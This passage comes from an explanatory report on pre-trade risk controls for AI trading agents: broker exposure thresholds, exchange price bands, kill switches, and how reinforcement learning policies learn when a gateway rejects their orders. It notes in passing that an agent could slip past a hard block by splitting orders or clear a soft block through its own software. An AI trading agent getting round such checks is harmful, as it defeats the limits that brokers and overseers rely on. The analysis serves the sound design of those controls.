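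A cancellation may arrive too late. If sellers are already offering 1,000 shares at $50, the exchange can fill the example order on arrival, leaving the agent with shares that its broker meant to stop it from buying. Scrambling is also risky because it works only if the exchange's software fails predictably, and malformed messages can cause problems for the exchange.

The checks must also be automated. SEC staff allow manual checks only for orders that people handle entirely by hand, such as one that a floor broker takes by telephone, writes on a paper ticket and trades in person. If any electronic system helps execute the order, the broker needs automated checks, so an agent's orders always need them.

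### How a broker chooses the threshold

SEC staff describe setting the dollar limit as a matter of "reasonable business judgment". The broker is supposed to investigate the customer's business, finances and trading patterns, record its reasons for the limit, and keep checking that the limit is still appropriate. It should be ready to show why it chose that amount and how the limit meaningfully restricts its potential losses.

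For the example fund, a broker might set the threshold at about $125,000, which is the agent's own cap of $100,000 plus a margin for rising prices and open orders. A threshold of $50 million would be just as automatic and hard, but it would allow 10,000 faulty orders of $5,000 each instead of 25.

If the fund's broker reaches the exchange through a second broker, the second broker's customer is the first broker, not the fund. The second broker sets its threshold for the first broker as a whole, so the fund shares that allowance with the first broker's other customers. An order from the agent may then be rejected because of those customers' orders rather than anything the agent did.

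### What counts against it

One commenter asked the SEC to let brokers count only completed trades toward the limit and block further orders once the total exceeded it. The SEC refused because fast algorithms can build up exposure before the trades are counted, so open orders also count toward the limit.

Counting every open order in full can greatly overstate the risk, since some strategies cancel most of their orders. The SEC lets brokers discount open orders, where appropriate, according to how likely they are to trade. Suppose a market maker has $2 million of bids open across many stocks, and only 5% of its bids normally trade. The broker could count them as $100,000. If the whole market then fell and every bid traded, the real exposure would be $2 million, 20 times what the broker had counted.

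A broker that uses such a discount must keep checking its accuracy. This matters more when the customer's agent learns, because the share of orders that are filled depends on the policy. If a retrained agent quotes closer to the market price, more of its orders will be filled, and a discount based on its earlier fill rate will be too large.

The threshold also leaves out some of the customer's trading. In question 15, the SEC staff explain that the broker should consider a customer's activity in all markets when it sets the threshold. Afterwards, it needs to count only securities orders sent to exchanges and alternative trading systems. If the example agent buys 1,000 shares on an exchange and 1,000 more from a wholesaler, the broker needs to count only the first purchase. Similarly, a fund with a large futures position could be close to insolvency when it had used almost none of its threshold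 for stocks.

The Market Access Rule covers stocks, options on stocks, exchange-traded funds, bonds and security-based swaps. It does not cover futures or options on futures. The staff's answer to question 4 makes an exception for security futures, which are contracts on individual stocks or narrow stock indexes, when they trade on an exchange or alternative trading system. If an agent buys a stock and hedges it with a future on a broad stock index, the rule covers only the stock trade.

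The Market Access Rule covers market makers' quotes. In their answer to question 1, the staff add that the controls should stop a faulty quoting system from flooding the market.

### One limit across several exchanges

A broker may apply its threshold at each exchange separately, as long as the separate limits add up to no more than the total. In the SEC's example, a customer has a $1 million limit and access to five venues. The broker can set a limit of $200,000 at each venue, but it may not raise one limit when the customer leaves another unused.

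With two exchanges, the example agent's $125,000 limit would become $62,500 at each. The agent could buy 1,000 shares on one exchange, but a second order for 1,000 there would be rejected, even though its total exposure would be $100,000, which is below the original limit. The same order would succeed on the other exchange. The fund faced the same compromise when it divided the limit between two agents.

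Alternatively, the broker can keep one central count that every order must update before it goes to an exchange. This lets the broker use the whole limit, but it makes every exchange connection depend on the central system. Under either design, the broker must keep the checks under its "direct and exclusive control", even if it uses an exchange's software.

### Where brokers have gone wrong

FINRA examines brokers for compliance with the rule. Its 2026 report describes compliance problems but does not give the number of firms with each one.

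Some brokers set thresholds that did not fit their business, or could not produce records to show why a figure was reasonable. Others set price and size limits without considering how much of a stock usually trades or how long the market takes to recover from a large order. A cap of 1,500 shares allows a single order to be 30% of the day's volume in a stock that trades 5,000 shares a day, but only a tiny fraction in one that trades millions.

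Other brokers left some order types out of their price checks. FINRA mentions limit-on-close orders (which trade only at the end of the day), market maker peg orders (whose prices follow the market automatically) and other aggressively priced orders. These orders can set off false alarms, but excluding them gives the agent a way around the limit. If the firm's software started sending the agent's purchases as limit-on-close orders, the broker's price check would no longer apply to them.

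FINRA also criticizes brokers that relied on several stand-alone systems and never looked at the combined result. Its example is a customer that sends too many messages across different connections and exchanges. If five connections each allow 200 messages a second, one customer can send 1,000 a second without triggering any limit. The exposure threshold has the same weakness if each system applies the full $125,000 instead of a share of it.

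### Hard and soft blocks

A broker or trading firm can stop an order with a hard block, or hold it with a soft block until a person releases it. The Market Access Rule requires the broker to reject an order that would exceed its exposure threshold, so a soft block is useful mainly as a warning below the threshold. Brokers also use soft blocks for orders that look wrong but may be intentional.

FINRA recommends that firms give staff written instructions for reviewing these held orders, record a reason for each release, and have a supervisor review those reasons separately. Without these steps, staff can start releasing orders out of habit. FINRA also recommends testing whether hard blocks trigger when an order reaches the limit.

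The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, defines a hard block more precisely. A block that a trader or trading desk can override does not count. Traders also must not be able to get around a hard block by splitting the blocked order into smaller ones. A learning agent could do this without intending to evade the limit. If the broker lowered the example agent's order cap to 500 shares, every order for 1,000 would fail, but ten orders for 100 would pass. When an algorithm splits a large order, ESMA expects the firm to check the original order, each smaller one and their running total.

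For soft blocks, ESMA suggests making the trader do something deliberate, such as typing the order's details again. This assumes the trader is a person. If the software that sends the agent's orders can also confirm the warning, it can clear the soft block without a person reviewing the order.

Soft blocks can also cause unwanted trades when an agent keeps trading while a person reviews a held order. Suppose the broker holds any order that would bring exposure above $90,000. The agent owns 1,000 shares and tries to buy 1,000 more at $50, which would bring its exposure to $100,000, so the broker holds the order. Two minutes later the price falls to $48 on bad news, and the agent sells its 1,000 shares. If a person now releases the old order, the agent buys 1,000 shares at up to $50 that its policy would no longer buy. An expiry time on held orders would prevent this.

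ESMA also recommends coding hard limits into the trading algorithm itself where possible, so that it cannot produce an order beyond them. This nearly recommends in-policy limits, but the wording would also allow an external check that runs after the policy has chosen an order and before the order leaves the program.

### The EU and UK put the duty on the trading firm too

The Market Access Rule requires the broker to run checks but does not require the fund to run its own. In the EU, Article 15 of a regulation known as RTS 6 requires an investment firm that trades by algorithm to run its own pre-trade checks. A firm that gives customers direct electronic access must also check their orders, using controls separate from the customers' own. If the example fund were an EU investment firm, its orders would go through two sets of required checks before they reached the exchange. If it were not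 an investment firm, the firm providing its access would be solely responsible for making sure its trading complied.

ESMA lists five checks under Article 15: price collars (the firm's own checks on its prices, not an exchange's band), maximum order values, maximum order volumes, limits on the number of messages, and limits on how often a strategy may execute repeatedly. The last two are more explicit than anything in the American list, and they apply directly to an agent that buys and sells the same 100 shares all day. Article 15 covers all financial instruments, including futures. Like the American rule, it also limits total exposure, by requiring firms to set market and credit risk limits and to block or cancel orders that would compromise their risk thresholds, where appropriate for each client. ESMA expects firms that provide electronic access to base their checks on each customer's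 credit and risk limits.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, states in its preamble that pre-trade controls should be applied before the firm submits an order to a trading venue. This suggests that Article 15, which describes price collars that "block or cancel" orders, does not permit the chase-and-cancel method that the SEC staff rejected.

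ESMA's briefing followed a 2024 review of firms' controls, prompted by a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets that began with a mistaken order at Citigroup. The review found that most firms had built the checks into their trading, but their methods for setting and managing them varied widely and were not always robust. The briefing is not binding, but it is unusually direct about learning systems. It says firms should consider the risks of trading signals from reinforcement learning and generative AI when they design their checks. It also suggests retesting an algorithm after retraining, and warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a major, untested change.

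The UK kept RTS 6 when it left the EU. Better Regulation's *Article 15 Pre-trade controls on order entry* lists the UK version as in force since December 31, 2020, with the same price, value and volume checks. In June 2026 the official text, *Pre-trade controls on order entry*, still included these duties, with a notice that some amendments had yet to be added. In August 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK regulator, relied on RTS 6 when it reviewed firms that trade with their own money, according to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys. Most of the firms understood their duties, but compliance varied considerably, according to a summary by another law firm, CMS.

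The FCA has since begun moving related EU standards into its own rulebook. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments* lists RTS 1 and RTS 7 as the standards to move and RTS 8 as one to revoke, but does not mention RTS 6. Jakubowski (2026), in *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks*, reported that in November 2026 the FCA told wholesale banks to strengthen their algorithmic trading controls after failures had left gaps in monitoring and given some banks positions they never intended to hold.

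## Price collars and other checks at the exchange

An order that passes the broker gateway's checks reaches an exchange, which checks it again, mainly on price. US stock exchanges share one set of price limits, called Limit Up-Limit Down, and some add their own checks. One exchange may reject an order that another would reprice and accept.

### How Limit Up-Limit Down sets its bands

In the "Flash Crash" on the afternoon of May 6, 2010, many US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. The exchanges and FINRA responded with a joint plan to keep trades in each stock within a band around its recent price. The plan took effect in April 2013. It received permanent approval in April 2019, according to its operators' website, LULD Plan.

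The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) contains the text of the plan. The firms that combine quotes and trades from all US exchanges also calculate the bands. They start with a reference price, which is the simple average of a stock's trade prices over the past five minutes. A new average replaces the old reference price only if it differs by at least 1%, and each reference price stays in force for at least 30 seconds. The day's first reference price is normally the opening price.

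The band extends above and below the reference price by a percentage set by the stock's tier and its closing price on the previous day. Tier 1 contains the stocks in the S&P 500 and Russell 1000 indexes and some exchange-traded products. Tier 2 contains nearly everything else.

| Previous close | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| More than $3 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
| Less than $0.75 | 75% or $0.15, whichever is less | 75% or $0.15, whichever is less |

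From 3:35 p.m. until the 4 p.m. close, the percentages double, except for Tier 2 stocks above $3.

The example stock's band of $47.50–$52.50 is therefore the Tier 1 band for most of the day, and a buy order at $53 is outside it. After 3:35 p.m. the band widens to $45–$55, which includes the order. If the stock were in Tier 2, the order would be inside the band all day.

The band also follows the market. If the five-minute average rises to $50.40, the reference price stays at $50, because the change is only 0.8%. If the average reaches $50.60, the band moves to between $48.07 and $53.13, and an order at $53 becomes acceptable. A stock could therefore climb steadily from $50 to $55 in ten minutes without a trade outside the band. If the price rises by 1% a minute, it stays about 2.5% above its five-minute average, and the reference price lags that average by at most about another 1%.

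The plan prohibits trades outside the band, bids displayed above it, and offers displayed below it. A bid at $45 is allowed because it does no harm while unfilled. The prohibition also covers trading venues that brokers run, so a wholesaler that fills an order from its own inventory must trade within the same band.

The plan's price band does not apply to opening, reopening and closing auctions on the stock's main exchange. According to FINRA, some brokers also leave limit-on-close orders out of their price checks, so the exchange's auction rules could be the only check on such an order.

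### When the price reaches the band

Suppose sellers have withdrawn during a sudden rally, leaving only 300 shares on offer at $52.50 or less. The agent's order to buy 1,000 shares buys all 300, and the exchange displays the other 700 as a bid at $52.50. The best bid in the country now equals the upper band, which puts the stock into a "limit state" on every exchange. The band stops moving, and trading can continue only within it.

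The limit state ends if, within 15 seconds, other traders sell the full 700 shares to the agent or the agent's firm cancels the order, and any other bids at $52.50 are also filled or cancelled. The processor then calculates a new band from the latest five-minute average. If any bid at $52.50 remains after 15 seconds, the stock's main exchange must declare a trading pause. Nobody may trade the stock on any venue during the pause, but exchanges may still display orders.

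After a five-minute pause, the main exchange tries to reopen trading with an auction, but it can extend the pause if it needs more time. The reopening price becomes the new reference price. If the pause is still running in the last ten minutes of the day, the exchange goes straight to its closing auction.

So one unfilled order from a faulty agent can pause trading in a stock for everyone. If another agent, working correctly, holds 2,000 shares and its policy draws "sell 1,000", its mask allows the sale, but the shares can't trade until the pause ends. That agent may not be able to tell whether trading is paused or its limit order is waiting for a buyer.

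### Wider bands overnight

These rules apply from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026) reported that major US exchanges would begin overnight trading on December 6, 2026. In August, the SEC approved a simpler set of bands for those sessions in its *Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026).

The overnight band applies from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. and stays fixed. It extends from 20% below the lower of two prices, the official close and the last trade as of 7:45 p.m., to 20% above the higher one. If the example stock closes at $50 and last trades at $52 in the evening, the band is $40 to $62.40, so the agent could pay $60 for a share that closed at $50.

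When a stock reaches the overnight band, trading doesn't pause automatically, but the stock's main exchange may choose to halt it. If it does, exchanges reject new orders and the stock stays closed for the rest of the session. The exchanges estimated from trades on Blue Ocean, an existing overnight venue, that the band would affect about one stock or fund a night. They plan to replace it with a moving band in 2027.

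Neither set of bands applies between 4 a.m. and 9:30 a.m. The exchanges left this gap because companies often publish results early in the morning and prices may need to move a long way.

### Rejecting an order or changing its price

The plan requires exchanges to prevent trades outside the band but lets each exchange decide how to handle orders that would cause them. Under the rule text in Nasdaq's *Exhibit 5* (2025), Nasdaq reprices an incoming limit order to buy above the upper band to the upper band. The general rule also allows Nasdaq to cancel orders that could trade outside the band.

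Suppose the broker's price check fails because its reference price is out of date, and the agent's order to buy 1,000 shares at $53 reaches Nasdaq. Nasdaq catches the faulty price and lowers the bid to $52.50, but if enough shares are on offer near $50, the agent still buys all 1,000 for about $50 each.

Depending on the message format the broker uses to connect, Nasdaq either adjusts an ordinary limit order only when it arrives or keeps adjusting it as the band moves, up to the original limit price. In the second case, if the upper band rises to $53.13 while part of the order is still waiting, Nasdaq moves the order back to $53. Each change gives the order a new time stamp and a new place in the queue. The fund's software needs to track these changes, because an order it records at $53 may be waiting at $52.50.

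The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) also rejects orders under its limit order price protection. The SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2024) describes how this check compares a buy order with the lowest current offer on any exchange, and a sell order with the highest bid. NYSE rejects an order if its price is at or beyond a set distance from that quote. The distance is 10% for stocks up to $25, 5% for stocks from $25.01 to $50 and 3% for stocks above $50, with a minimum of 15 cents.

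If the lowest offer is $50, NYSE rejects any buy order at $52.50 or more, including the agent's order at $53. It does so even after 3:35 p.m., when the plan's band would allow $53. If the lowest offer rises by one cent to $50.01, the allowed distance drops from 5% to 3%, and the cutoff falls to about $51.51. NYSE would then reject an order at $52 that it would have accepted when the lowest offer was $50.

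The check used to switch off when there was no offer to compare with. At members' request, NYSE changed it so that during the main session it instead uses the day's last trade of a standard-sized lot or, if there was none, the previous day's official close. NYSE did not make this change for its early session, when overnight news may have moved a stock's fair price well beyond these percentages.

### Price banding on a futures exchange

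CME Group, which runs large US futures exchanges, also rejects orders outside its price band. *Limits and Banding*, part of its technical documentation, describes a fixed band value for each product. CME's system adds this value to the last price to get the highest acceptable bid and subtracts it to get the lowest acceptable offer. If the last price were 2,000 and the band value 100, for example, the system would reject a bid at 2,101.

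The "last price" does not have to come from a trade, because a higher bid or a lower offer can replace it. A series of small steps can therefore move the band, just as trades do for stocks. CME presents this as a benefit because the band does not lock the market when prices change quickly. Staff can also widen the band, and CME Group's *GCC Price Banding* says they may suspend it temporarily in a volatile market.

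CME instead fills a market order only at the best available price, so the order needs no separate price check. In CME's example, a trader sends a market order to buy 100 contracts when 25 are on offer at 150.00 and more at higher prices. The trader gets 25 contracts at 150.00, and the remaining 75 become a bid at that price.

Some futures also have daily price limits, which override the band. CME accepts and holds certain long-lasting orders priced outside these limits. In another of its examples, someone enters an order to buy corn futures at 5600 when the day's range starts at 5612. The next day the range starts at 5412, and the order trades. If an agent places an order like this and its software treats the order as inactive, the agent may acquire a position a day later that its policy would no longer choose.

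### Size caps, credit limits and kill switches

Exchanges also offer their members checks unrelated to price. On its Pearl stock exchange, MIAX (2023) rejects any order above a maximum size, which the member (the broker, not the fund) can set anywhere from one share to a million. The default of 25,000 shares is far above the example broker's cap of 1,500 and would let through a mistaken order for 10,000.

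Some exchanges offer credit limits too. NYSE's Rule 7.19 lets a member set a maximum daily dollar amount for its orders. The total includes open orders and adds purchases and sales together rather than netting them. When a member reaches the limit, NYSE can send a warning, block new orders, or block new orders and cancel existing ones, depending on what the member chose in advance.

Because this limit adds purchases and sales together, it can stop the buy-and-sell loop that a net exposure threshold can miss. At $50 a share, each order for 100 shares adds $5,000, so a $1 million limit stops the loop after 200 orders. But an agent that trades often can also reach the gross limit without holding any stock. Buying and selling 1,000 shares ten times at the same price uses the whole $1 million.

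A kill switch is a command that cancels a member's open orders, blocks new ones, or does both. It stops a runaway agent quickly but does not sell what the agent has already bought. If the agent holds 2,000 shares worth $100,000 when the broker uses the switch, it still holds them afterward and cannot sell them through the blocked connection. The switch also works on only one exchange, so stopping an agent with orders on five exchanges takes five commands, or one system at the broker that sends all five.

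The broker must also choose how much to switch off. If the fund shares an identifier with the broker's other customers, a shutdown command for that identifier cancels their orders too. Giving the agent its own identifier or connection avoids this.

EU law requires trading venues to run several of these controls. The European Commission's Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584, known as RTS 7, requires price collars and limits on the value and volume of each order. Venues must reject an order that exceeds a limit, although they may make a temporary exception for a particular order at a member's request. They must also limit how many orders each member can send per second and have a way to manage sharp price moves.

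RTS 7 also requires venues to have a kill switch that can cancel a member's unexecuted orders when the member asks, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after a suspension. The venue's duties are separate from the trading firm's own checks under RTS 6. If the fund and its broker were both EU investment firms, one order could pass through price collars at the fund, the broker, and the venue before it traded.

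### What a price check leaves out

Suppose the agent holds 1,200 shares, but the report on its last purchase of 1,000 is late, so the fund's software shows only 200. The mask allows another purchase of 1,000, and the agent sends an order at $50.05. If the order trades, the agent will hold 2,200 shares, 200 over its cap.

The broker calculates an exposure of $110,110, below its limit of $125,000, and passes the order on. The exchange compares the order's price of $50.05 with the upper band of $52.50 and accepts the order. Both checks have worked correctly, but the 2,000-share cap exists only in the fund's software, and the exchange does not have the cap or the agent's true position.

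An exchange has the order's price, size and type, the identifier it was submitted under, the public quotes, and a record of the member's activity on that exchange. Its credit tools can count that activity, but not shares the fund bought on another exchange or through another broker. They also can't determine whether a purchase closes a short position or adds to a large holding. The exchange has no information about how much the fund can afford to lose.

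The band is therefore the same for a fund with $200,000 as for one with $20 billion. Its purpose is to stop one bad order from producing trades far from the market price, which could mislead other traders and trigger their orders. CME likewise describes its banding as a way to prevent market-moving trades that it would later have to cancel. The band also saves the sender money when an order is wildly mispriced, such as the purchase at $500 in the earlier example.

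A trading pause, unlike a loss limit, does not cap what the agent can lose. Suppose the agent bought 2,000 shares at $50 and bad news arrives. The price falls to $47.50, sellers remain at the lower band for 15 seconds, and trading pauses. Five minutes later the stock reopens at $44, with a new band from $41.80 to $46.20. The agent has lost $12,000 without any breach of the plan, because the pause is meant to let the price move a lot when the news justifies it. The stock can then fall another 5% before it reaches the new lower band.

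## What a policy learns when its orders are only rejected from outside

A broker or an exchange can reject a bad order, but this doesn't change the policy that produced it. If the policy trained without the gateway, its training included no rejections, and it may send the same order repeatedly. If it trained with the gateway in place, it can learn at most that a rejected order has the same result as holding.

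For this section, suppose the fund has removed the example agent's own cap, so only the outside limits remain. The agent holds 2,000 shares at $50, and the broker's $125,000 exposure limit blocks a purchase of 1,000 more.

### A policy that never met the gateway

Suppose the fund trained the agent in a simulator that executed every order, then froze the policy and connected it to the broker. Buying earned high rewards in the simulator, so the policy gives "buy 1,000" a probability of 0.98. The agent samples that action, the gateway rejects the order, and the agent still holds 2,000 shares. If prices have barely moved, the next observation is almost the same, and the policy again gives "buy 1,000" a probability of 0.98.

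With p as that probability, the average number of rejections before the agent does something else is

p / (1 − p) = 0.98 / 0.02 = 49

About one such run in eight lasts 100 rejections or more. An agent that decides once a minute would spend most of an hour on an average run. With p at 0.30, the average is less than half a rejection, so the loop mainly affects policies that strongly favor one action. A policy that always takes its highest-rated action, as Q-learning traders usually do, can be worse, because it repeats the order until some input changes enough for another action to be rated higher.

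The account is no worse off than if the agent had held for 49 steps, but the agent misses trades that the broker would have allowed, such as buying 100 shares. Each attempt is also a message, so a fast loop can hit message-rate limits. If the price drops below $41.67, 3,000 shares are worth less than $125,000, so the next repeat goes through and the agent buys 1,000 shares in the middle of a sharp fall.

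Robotics researchers call a similar pattern chattering. A safety filter is software that replaces a controller's unsafe actions with safe ones, and a controller designed without the filter may keep choosing actions that the filter must replace. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured the effect on a simulated drone that had to follow a figure-eight extending slightly beyond its permitted area. Policies trained without the filter scored 222 out of 250 with it off, but only 200 with it on. Policies trained with the filter, a penalty for each correction and safe starting positions scored 214 with the filter on, and their motor commands changed less than half as abruptly.

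Much of that gain did not require training with the filter. Policies trained without it, but with a suitable penalty for breaking the limits, scored 210 when the researchers added it later. The drone's filter also made the smallest correction that kept the drone safe, whereas a broker's gateway refuses the whole order, so the size of the loss is weak evidence about trading.

### A policy that trained with the gateway

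Now suppose the fund includes the gateway in training. For simplicity, the agent has only three actions, each with a probability of one third: hold, buy 1,000 or sell 1,000. Holding is worth 0. Buying is also worth 0, because the gateway blocks the order and nothing changes. Selling is worth −1, because the agent pays the spread and gives up an expected gain.

In the earlier masking example, the gradient for each score depended on which action the agent drew. Multiplying that gradient by the value of the drawn action and averaging over all possible draws gives

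gradient for the score of a = π(a) × (Q(a) − V)

where Q(a) is the value of action a and V is the policy's average value, here −1/3. Training therefore raises the score of any action that does better than the current average. For both holding and the blocked purchase, the gradient is 1/3 × (0 + 1/3) = 1/9. For selling it is 1/3 × (−1 + 1/3) = −2/9.

The table compares this with subtracting 0.1 from the reward for each rejection, and with masking the purchase so that holding and selling each have a probability of one half.

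| Action | Rejection only | Rejection with a 0.1 penalty | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | +0.111 | +0.122 | +0.250 |
| Buy 1,000 (blocked) | +0.111 | +0.089 | 0 |
| Sell 1,000 | −0.222 | −0.211 | −0.250 |

With rejection alone, the scores for holding and for the blocked purchase rise at the same rate. As training continues, the agent stops selling. It eventually holds at half of its steps and sends the purchase order, which the broker refuses, at the other half. This policy is optimal under the training reward, because it earns 0 and no other policy earns more.

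Assuming equal starting probabilities also understates the problem. The same network scores the actions when the agent holds few shares and buying is profitable, so the policy may already favor buying when it reaches the limit. Suppose it starts with 60% on the purchase and 20% on each of the other actions. The gradients are then +0.12 for the blocked purchase, +0.04 for holding and −0.16 for selling, so the policy's preference for the purchase grows even though the order never trades.

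The 0.1 penalty breaks the tie, but slowly. At first the blocked purchase is worth −0.1 and the average action about −0.37, so the purchase's score still rises. If training follows these gradients exactly, the purchase's probability climbs from 33% to about 39% before it starts to fall. The purchase's score starts to fall only when the agent sells at fewer than about 7% of its steps.

This penalty can be smaller than the one in the first section, which had to outweigh a $500 expected profit from breaking a limit. A blocked order earns nothing, so in this example even a small penalty eventually makes holding the better choice. The mask works faster because it removes buying as an option, and all of the probability taken from selling goes to holding.

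### Rejected moves in a strategy game

The experiments in this section come from games, robots and, in one case, a building's energy system, and none involve markets. An early experiment by Huang and Ontañón is the closest to a broker's gateway, because their game discards invalid moves.

In the game, a worker collects resources and carries them to a base. The agent earns one point for each pickup and each delivery, and the task counts as solved at 40 points. An episode lasts at most 200 steps. At each step the agent must choose the square whose unit should act. The largest map has 576 squares, and usually only two of them hold a unit the agent can command, so a random choice is valid about 0.35% of the time.

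Huang and Ontañón trained agents with no penalty for invalid choices, with penalties of three sizes, and with a mask. They also tested the mask-trained agents without the mask. The results below are for the largest map, averaged over four training runs.

| Training | Invalid choices per episode | Points |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 199 | 0.5 |
| Penalty of 0.01 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Penalty of 0.1 | 0 | 0.25 |
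| Penalty of 1 | 50 | 0 |
| Mask | Mask prevents them | 40 |
| Mask, then removed for the test | 151 | 17 |

Without a penalty, the agent wasted almost every step on invalid choices. The two smaller penalties stopped these choices, but those agents hardly ever collected anything because they had learned to avoid the penalty without learning the task. With the largest penalty, the agent still made about 50 invalid choices and scored no points.

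Penalties did better on the smallest map, where a random choice is valid one time in eight. The agent solved the task there with a penalty of 0.01, but a penalty of 0.1 lowered the average score to 30 points and a penalty of 1 lowered it to zero. A penalty that works for one set of limits can therefore fail for another.

The last row of the table is the frozen policy again. Training with a mask gave the agent no reason to learn to avoid the masked choices, and without the mask it made them at about three steps in four. Huang and Ontañón point out that it still collected far more reward than any agent trained with penalties. For a trader, though, having three of every four orders rejected would be a serious fault, even if the fourth made money.

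The example trader would have less trouble finding a valid action, because at 2,000 shares the broker blocks only one of its five actions. But its indifference between holding and placing an order that gets blocked doesn't depend on the number of actions, as the three-action example shows.

### The same safeguard, outside or inside the policy

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares two places for the same safeguard. In the first version, the safeguard is part of the environment. It corrects the action the agent proposes, and the learning algorithm has to infer the effect from the results. In the second, the correction is the last step of the policy, and the algorithm calculates how changing the proposal would change the corrected action. The first version corresponds to an external limit and the second to an in-policy limit,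 except that both correct actions by projection, whereas a gateway rejects orders.

Markgraf and colleagues first prove that the best achievable result is the same in both versions. Each step runs from observation to proposed action to corrected action to outcome, whether the correction is treated as part of the policy or part of the environment.

For some algorithms, even the training is identical. Advantage actor-critic, for example, learns a value for each state rather than each action, and adjusts the probability of the action the policy proposed. Neither quantity depends on whether the correction happens inside or outside the policy, so two copies that start with the same parameters and see the same data will make the same updates.

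The versions differ for algorithms that use a critic, a second network that estimates the value of every action. These algorithms adjust the policy toward actions with higher estimates. Projection turns every proposal above the limit into the same purchase, so all of those proposals have the same value. A perfectly accurate critic's estimates are therefore flat above the limit and don't move the policy back toward it.

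Putting the safeguard inside the policy moves this problem to the projection step. The critic then evaluates only allowed actions, but the projection has exactly zero slope beyond the limit, as the section on in-policy limits explained. With an external safeguard, the small errors that any real critic makes can give the policy enough slope to escape the flat region.

Experiments support this account. Markgraf and colleagues tested one such algorithm on balancing a pendulum, stabilizing a drone, navigating around obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. On its own, the in-policy version scored worse than the external one on every task except the pendulum. With added terms that pull proposals back toward the allowed range, it matched or beat the external version but took roughly 3 to 12 times as much computing time. The extra time comes from solving and differentiating an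 optimization problem at each step. It would hardly matter for a single stock, where projection only clips a number.

A policy that outputs order sizes learns something different from rejection than from projection. If the limit is 500 shares, projection reduces an order for 501 shares to 500, while a gateway rejects the whole order. Suppose each share is worth buying and the agent's order sizes are normally distributed around a target, with a standard deviation of 100 shares.

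| Target size | Average purchase with projection | Average purchase with rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 375 | 370 | 317 |
| 500 | 460 | 210 |
| 700 | 499 | 10 |

With projection, the agent always buys slightly more when it raises its target, so training pushes the target past the limit. With rejection, the best target is about 375, and training pushes the agent to leave a margin below the limit. The agent can learn this only if some of its orders are accepted. An agent that starts with a target of 1,000 almost never has an order accepted, so it has almost no evidence that a smaller order would be.

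### When training suppresses allowed orders

In the three-action example, training raised the score of a blocked order. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite failure, in which an agent learns to avoid an action even where it is allowed.

One test uses Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions. The agent can descend to the next dungeon floor only from a staircase. Early in training it spends nearly all its time elsewhere, where trying to descend achieves nothing, and each update lowers the score for descending. The same parameters produce that score at a staircase, so it falls there too. The probability of descending at a staircase started at about 2.3% and dropped below 0.01% within 50 million frames. It then stayed below 1% for more than 100 million frames. With a mask, the probability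 remained high throughout.

Zabounidis and colleagues prove a bound on this probability for a simplified network:

π_T(a | s*) ≤ e^(−K_T) / n

Here s* is a state the agent has not yet visited and in which action a is allowed, n is the number of actions, and K_T is the total suppression after T updates. With five actions, a K_T of 3 is enough to reduce the probability of a in s* from 20% to 1% or lower.

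The result has two main conditions. First, the network must represent s* much like the states the agent has visited, which is likely for a trader whose position is one of many inputs. Second, the blocked action must be strictly worse than the best allowed action in every visited state. Zabounidis and colleagues consider this condition natural in games, where an action that does nothing is worse than one that makes progress.

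The second condition fails for a trader whenever holding is best. A rejected order leaves the agent exactly where holding would, so the blocked action has the same value as the best allowed one. In the three-action example, the score of the blocked purchase therefore rises. If selling is best instead, with a value of +1, the gradients are −1/9 for holding, −1/9 for the blocked purchase and +2/9 for selling, so the purchase's score falls.

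A policy can therefore develop either fault, depending on the market it trained in. An agent that spent much of its training at the exposure limit in falling markets may later be reluctant to buy even when it holds nothing, while one that sat at the limit in calm or rising markets may constantly send buy orders that get blocked.

A penalty for rejections would make a blocked purchase worse than holding, but the purchase's score would not necessarily fall immediately. An action's score falls only when the action is worse than the policy's average, and in the earlier example with a 0.1 penalty, the blocked purchase is still better than average.

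Suppression mostly slowed the Craftax agents' learning. With the strongest of three network designs, agents trained without a mask eventually scored 43.9, compared with 45.6 for agents that used one. But the agents that used a mask scored −0.9 when they had to act without it.

Their remedy is to train the network to predict which actions are allowed while it also learns the task. Using those predictions in place of the true mask, the agent scored 43.2. A trader could use the same method to predict which orders a broker will accept, particularly if the broker doesn't disclose all its rules. The predictor can be wrong, so it isn't a hard limit. But if the gateway is still in place, it will reject an order that the predictor wrongly expected the broker to accept, and the limit won't be breached.

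### The case for leaving the limit outside

Despite these failures, an external limit need not make a policy worse. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, an agent that trains and operates behind the same filter can do as well in the long run as the best policy that never proposes an unsafe action.

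The filter leaves safe actions alone, so the agent can still use any safe policy unchanged. The filter also makes every other policy safe, so no filtered policy can outperform the best safe one. The best result with the filter therefore equals the best safe result. The work by Markgraf and colleagues lets the filter substitute only the nearest safe action, while this proof allows any safe action. Rejecting an order amounts to replacing it with "hold," so the proof covers rejection if holding is safe.

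The proof requires a filter that changes only unsafe actions. The filter's rules, the rewards and the way the environment responds must not change over time. The rewards must be bounded, the agent must start in a safe state, and a safe action must always exist. The fund must keep the same filter when it deploys the agent, and the learning algorithm must be one that would reach the best policy in an ordinary problem of this kind.

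A broker's gateway only partly meets these conditions. It refuses some harmless orders, such as a deliberate second purchase that looks like a duplicate. Its thresholds change when the broker reviews the customer. If the fund shares an allowance with other customers, their orders, which the agent cannot observe, can determine whether the agent's order passes. Markets change too, and a price rise can push a position over a dollar limit even if the agent places no order.

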